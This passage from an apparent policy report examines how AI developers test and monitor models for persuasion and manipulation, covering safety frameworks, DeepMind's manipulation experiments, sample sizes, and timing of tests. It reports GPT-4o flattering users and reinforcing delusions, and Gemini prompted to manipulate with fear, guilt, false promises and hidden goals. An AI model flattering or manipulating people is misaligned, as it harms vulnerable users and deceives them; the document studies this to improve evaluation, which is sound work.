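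Reporting standards also change, and OpenAI publishes only the influence operations that it detects and chooses to disclose, so a rise in its ratings may not reflect real growth. The five operations in one of its early reports all rated 2 or lower. The highest rating in 2026 was 5, but the June 2026 campaigns rated 1. OpenAI has also lowered an earlier rating after researchers found that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. It warns that its future estimates of users' distress may not be comparable with past ones.

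Developers also replace models, and one operation may use several. The Chinese user's reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models that people can run on their own computers, where OpenAI can't see them. So an incident often can't be matched to a model of known size or competence. To find a trend, a developer would have to randomly assign similar users to older or newer models over the same period and compare the harm per user.

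### Whether the dangerous threshold is low

The same evidence supports a more worrying interpretation. If GPT-4o could reinforce delusions without expert skill at reading minds, then serious harm may require little social skill, and models may already have enough. On this view, it matters little that belief tracking or persuasion now improves more slowly than coding, and a developer who treats superhuman persuasion as the warning sign could miss serious harm from less persuasive models.

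This argument is convincing for vulnerable people in long, private contact with a chatbot. A chatbot's agreement alone can be dangerous to someone who is losing touch with reality, and a system with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among them. The argument is weaker for political persuasion, where the covert assistant had little effect even though its models were highly persuasive in direct conversation. For scams, human criminals were already causing serious harm without AI, so AI-assisted scams don't show how much the models added.

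The threshold therefore depends on both the model and how people use it. The same model could be fairly safe as an occasional search tool but dangerous as a constant companion.

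## What this means for the order of safety testing

Developers have limited time to test a model before releasing it. A hacking test can run unattended, but a persuasion experiment needs hundreds or thousands of people, so developers must decide which models need one and when to run it. The best choice depends on whether persuasion improves mainly with general competence, steadily over time, or through changes in training and product design.

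### Current rules

OpenAI used to track persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it measures before releasing a model. It stopped in April 2025 with the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse, according to its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

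OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI wrote that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and that many of its problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It didn't go through the criteria one by one.

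OpenAI's case is strongest on severity and measurement. OpenAI requires a measure that closely tracks severe harm. Researchers can measure a shift in opinion to within a point or two, but nobody knows how large a shift would lead to thousands of deaths. The case is weaker on the other criteria. OpenAI counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible at a larger scale or lower cost, and a campaign of millions of personal conversations could qualify. The harm could also last, because an election result stands even though shifts in opinion usually fade.

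The same document created a list of research categories for risks, such as nuclear weapons, that don't yet meet the criteria. OpenAI could have put persuasion there and continued to develop tests for it. Instead, the list mentions persuasion only in the form of social engineering, as one part of a model's ability to carry out a long attack by itself.

Experts disagreed about the new framework, according to Fortune (2025). Some critics singled out the removal of persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. He accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". His objection matters for persuasion too, because further training can make a model more persuasive without making it larger. A wider review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025),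 found that some developers' commitments had weakened without clear justification, although OpenAI did give a reason for dropping persuasion.

Manipulation reappears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document that explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI defines tiers of increasing danger for the other three risks and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than testing them beforehand.

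Google DeepMind tests for manipulation before release. It added a manipulation threshold to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1 (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect severe, large-scale harm. Google calls this threshold exploratory. It recommends weaker protection against theft for such a model than for one that could automate AI research, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds that give earlier warning of some risks, but not of manipulation.

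Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The policy's table of thresholds mentions manipulation only as something a misaligned model might do. Anthropic assesses harmful manipulation under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements.

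Anthropic runs a related test before release. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, describes a simulated social media platform on which a model has to run an entire campaign, such as one to discourage people from voting, despite moderators and opponents. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the second tier of its manipulation threshold. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because scores on the test seem to have reached their ceiling and the targets were simulated.

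Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models on the European market, which in 2025 included o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *AI Act Documents*. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the text in Zacherl's online edition. Signatories must identify large-scale risks through a structured process, under a rule reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Harmful manipulation is one of four risks the Code specifies, and a developer's framework hosted by METR (2025) covers the same four as OpenAI's.

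Regulation therefore seems to be the main reason that OpenAI and Anthropic list manipulation as a separate risk category. Neither includes it among the thresholds in its voluntary policy, though Google does. If the legal requirements weakened, OpenAI and Anthropic would have no published commitment to assess manipulation before release.

### Monitoring instead of testing

Some of the evidence from deployed systems supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring. The reach of an influence operation depended heavily on who posted the text, and testing the model alone can't predict that. A company can also withdraw a model it hosts, as OpenAI did within days when GPT-4o became sycophantic.

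The same episode shows the risk of relying on monitoring. OpenAI released that update nine days after publishing the new Preparedness Framework, and millions of people could use it before the company acted. The problem was also unusually easy to notice, because users saw the flattery and complained. A model that gradually moved its users towards one political position might not prompt any complaints.

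Monitoring also doesn't help once a developer has published a model's parameters, because anyone can then run the model where the developer can't see it or take it back. When a company hosts the model itself, it can identify and count the accounts it bans for running influence campaigns, but it can't tell from their messages whether readers changed their minds. Experiments are needed to measure how much a model influences the people it reaches.

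### Google DeepMind's toolkit

The AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, so they have to measure something milder. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The company has published the materials so that others can repeat the tests.

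The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. After participants rated their view from 0 to 100, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first group talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which was told to use manipulative techniques to pursue a hidden goal, such as getting them to favour a riskier investment fund. The second group talked to the model with the same kind of goal, but it was not told to manipulate and was told not to deceive. The third group read cards that also favoured one side.

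Afterwards, participants rated their view again and chose whether to act on it. In the policy studies they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the finance studies they could ask to see an adviser and invest a bonus, and in the health studies they could consult an adviser and give up a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

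The toolkit separates efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, from propensity, which is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. The researchers express efficacy as an odds ratio. If 30% of people who read the cards switched sides and 45% of those who talked to the model did, the odds of switching would be 0.43 and 0.82, giving a ratio of 1.9. The table shows how the model compared with the cards.

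| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view grew stronger | More often | More often, especially with the instruction to manipulate | Less often without the instruction |
| Switched sides | More often | More often | More often, but only with the instruction |
| Petition or adviser | More often | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave up or risked money | No clear difference | More often | No clear difference |

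The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) concludes that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another, so developers should test each high-stakes use separately. But the comparison between domains is flawed because the health cards, which took the form of focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive and gave the model a harder standard to beat. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards.

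Results in India also differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the two Western countries often had similar results. The policies varied by country, so this difference may not be entirely cultural. Even so, a test on British or American volunteers alone is a poor basis for a claim about users worldwide.

Another language model measured propensity by checking the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in their effect on people's policy views or actions. Counting manipulative replies is much cheaper than running an experiment on people, but here it would not have predicted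 which version had more influence.

Some techniques may be counterproductive. People changed their views less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These correlations don't establish cause, since a model might appeal to guilt because the listener is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they tested.

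Neither version of the test would reliably catch a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the researchers always gave the model a goal. GPT-4o flattered and encouraged users without anyone telling it to change their minds. To detect that, a developer has to observe how a model with no assigned goal responds to users who are angry, deluded or lonely. The toolkit also covers only typed conversations on a single occasion. King writes that Google DeepMind plans to add sound, images, video and agentic abilities and is looking for an ethical way to test discussions of deeply held beliefs.

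### How many people a test needs

Showing that a model can persuade people is fairly cheap, but showing that a new model is more persuasive than the last one is expensive. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

participants. Here s is the residual standard deviation, which measures how much people's final ratings vary after accounting for their initial ratings. The calculations below assume 20 points. A developer planning a real test should replace this with a published value from a similar experiment, because the required number grows with its square.

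When s is 20 points, detecting a 10-point difference from a control group takes only about 63 people per group. The table shows the group sizes needed to detect some smaller differences found in earlier experiments, for this value of s and two others.

| Difference to detect | Points | s = 15 | s = 20 | s = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 19,000 | 34,000 | 53,000 |
| Ten times the computation | 1.59 | 1,400 | 2,500 | 3,900 |
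| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 | 660 | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Older and newer GPT-4o | 3.50 | 290 | 510 | 800 |
| AI's lead over coached debaters | 4.10 | 210 | 370 | 580 |

Google DeepMind ran nine studies with an average of about 374 people per group. If it had compared average ratings, each study could have detected differences as small as about 4.1 points, but not the smaller gain expected from a tenfold increase in computation. Pooling the three countries would have lowered the detectable difference to about 2.4 points. The actual studies were probably less sensitive, because Google DeepMind sorted most results into yes or no, which discards information about how far each person moved.

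For a large developer, time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. If each participant cost £5, comparing two models with 2,500 people each would cost £25,000. Repeating that for three domains in three countries would cost £225,000 and need 45,000 people, more than four times as many as took part in all nine of Google DeepMind's studies. The British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more than 45,000 people, but they ran from December to May. A developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait that long each time.

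The formula also assumes that each conversation provides independent evidence. But one model may be better at arguing about pensions and another about immigration, so 2,500 conversations about a single policy are weak evidence of how the models compare on others. Spreading the conversations over many topics helps. So does retesting the older model in the same experiment, because participants and public debate may have changed since the developer last tested it.

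A developer could reduce the cost by testing whether a model exceeds a danger threshold instead of measuring every small gain. With 500 people per group, the 95% margin of error on the model's effect would be about 2.5 points either way. That is enough to distinguish an effect of 11 points from one of 20, but not from one of 12. However, no developer has published how many points it considers dangerous. Google defines its threshold in terms of severe consequences, and to link a shift in opinion to those consequences, a developer would need to know how many people the model will talk to and about what.

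### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

Language models can play the listeners in thousands of conversations overnight, so developers would not need to recruit people. To replace people, simulated listeners would have to rank models in the same order as people do. Checking whether a model crosses a danger threshold would be more demanding, because the simulated effects would also have to be the same size as the effects on people.

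Existing checks suggest that simulated listeners can be a poor guide to how well a model persuades people. In the game that Moore and colleagues designed, human persuaders clearly did better than o3 when the target was a programmed bot with hidden values, but o3 won more often than they did when the target was a person. A developer relying on the bot would have concluded that o3 was a weak persuader. That bot followed fixed rules, but results can also mislead when language models play the listeners. In Liu and colleagues' AI-to-AI experiments, the persuaders' scores depended heavily on how easily the listeners gave in.

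Simulated listeners can also change how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative techniques more often in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because simulated and real participants respond differently. A test with simulated users could therefore overstate how often a model will manipulate real people.

Outside persuasion, studies of simulated participants have had mixed results. GPT-4 forecast the results of experiments well, but models that played the participants often failed to reproduce the human results. Predicting an experiment's average result may therefore be more promising than simulating each participant.

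The reward model from the British experiments, which predicted how much a reply would change a listener's views, is an example of that approach. It helped leading commercial models much less than open Llama models, possibly because it was poor at distinguishing good replies from slightly better ones. A test of frontier models has to make that distinction.

For now, simulated listeners are more useful for deciding which models to test on people. A developer could run them on every new version and start a human experiment when the score rises sharply. To check whether this works, researchers would need to test perhaps ten models on both simulated and human listeners and compare the rankings. They would have to repeat the check as models improve, because a test can stop distinguishing between models, as seems to have happened with Anthropic's influence-campaign test.

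### When to test

One possible rule is to test manipulation whenever a model's general competence jumps. Google's current procedure is close to this. Google assesses dangerous abilities before the first public release of a new frontier model. After later rounds of post-training, it checks for a material increase in ability, partly through general benchmarks, and decides whether to repeat the full assessment. The advantage is that general benchmarks take few resources to run, and outsiders can run many of them.

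This rule would be the best choice if persuasiveness closely tracked general competence, even among models from different companies. Researchers could test this with 20 or 30 recent models, using the same topics and several prompts for each model. Current evidence suggests a link among weaker models but almost none among the few frontier models compared so far. The rule would also have missed the increase in GPT-4o's persuasiveness if its general benchmark scores had barely changed at the same time.

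Some social abilities should improve as agents become more capable in general, so a jump on agentic benchmarks is a good reason to test them again. Running an influence campaign, for example, takes planning, tool use and many steps as well as persuasion. Identifying an anonymous user from scattered posts is a similar agentic task.

A second rule is to test at fixed intervals, whether or not the models have changed. Anthropic already publishes reports on its most serious risks every three to six months, though it doesn't list manipulation among the thresholds those reports cover. A regulator can easily check whether a company kept to a schedule, and the company can't avoid a test by arguing that its latest update was too small to matter.

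Testing at fixed intervals makes most sense if a model's influence changes even when the model doesn't. People might come to trust a familiar assistant more each year, or learn to recognise its style and discount it. Repeating an experiment with an unchanged model would reveal this. In the contests between AI and human persuaders, the effect was about the same in studies several months apart, but these studies used several models and new participants, so they provide little evidence about growing trust or resistance.

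If persuasion improves slowly and steadily, frequent tests are a poor way to track it. Growth in computation alone would add about 1.3 points a year, and detecting a gain of that size takes about 3,700 people per group. The gain after six months would be 0.65 points, which would take about 15,000 people per group to detect. Testing twice a year instead of once would therefore require eight times as many people in total. A developer can avoid this by comparing each new model with the same old one, so that small gains add up until they are large enough to detect.

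The third rule is to test after changes in post-training or product design. Examples include rewarding a model for users' approval, giving it a companion's personality, letting it remember months of conversation, or having it message users first. OpenAI already has a similar rule for its tracked risks, under which significant new features can require a new assessment. But persuasion isn't a tracked risk, so a feature that made ChatGPT more persuasive wouldn't trigger one.

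This rule would be best if models with the same general competence differed widely in their influence, or if one model had very different effects in different products. The evidence for the first pattern is fairly good. Two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more persuasive than Grok 4 despite having the same score on a general competence index. The evidence that effects vary by product is mostly observational. A company could test this properly by randomly assigning users to versions of a product with and without long-term memory and comparing how much each version influenced them over several months.

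On present evidence, the best time to test for persuasion and emotional dependence is when training or product design changes, with an occasional scheduled test to catch slower growth. Tests of influence campaigns and other agentic tasks are better run after a jump in general competence. Hacking tests should still run on every new frontier model, because technical skills have recently improved faster and the tests are automatic. But persuasion experiments with human participants may have to start before hacking tests, even when they are less urgent, because they take longer.

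Developers often continue post-training, the training that affects persuasion most, until shortly before release. If the human experiment starts early, the model people talk to may therefore differ from the released one. One solution is to test an early version on people, compare it with the final version in automated tests, and run a smaller human experiment if the two versions behave differently. The automated tests would detect a large change in flattery or manipulative techniques, but they could miss that the model had learned to argue better.

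Outsiders also can't see most changes in post-training. Anyone can notice when a chatbot gains a voice or a memory, but only the company knows when it starts rewarding the model for users' approval. Governments that want models tested after such changes would have to require developers to report the changes and keep the previous version available, so that an independent tester can compare the two.
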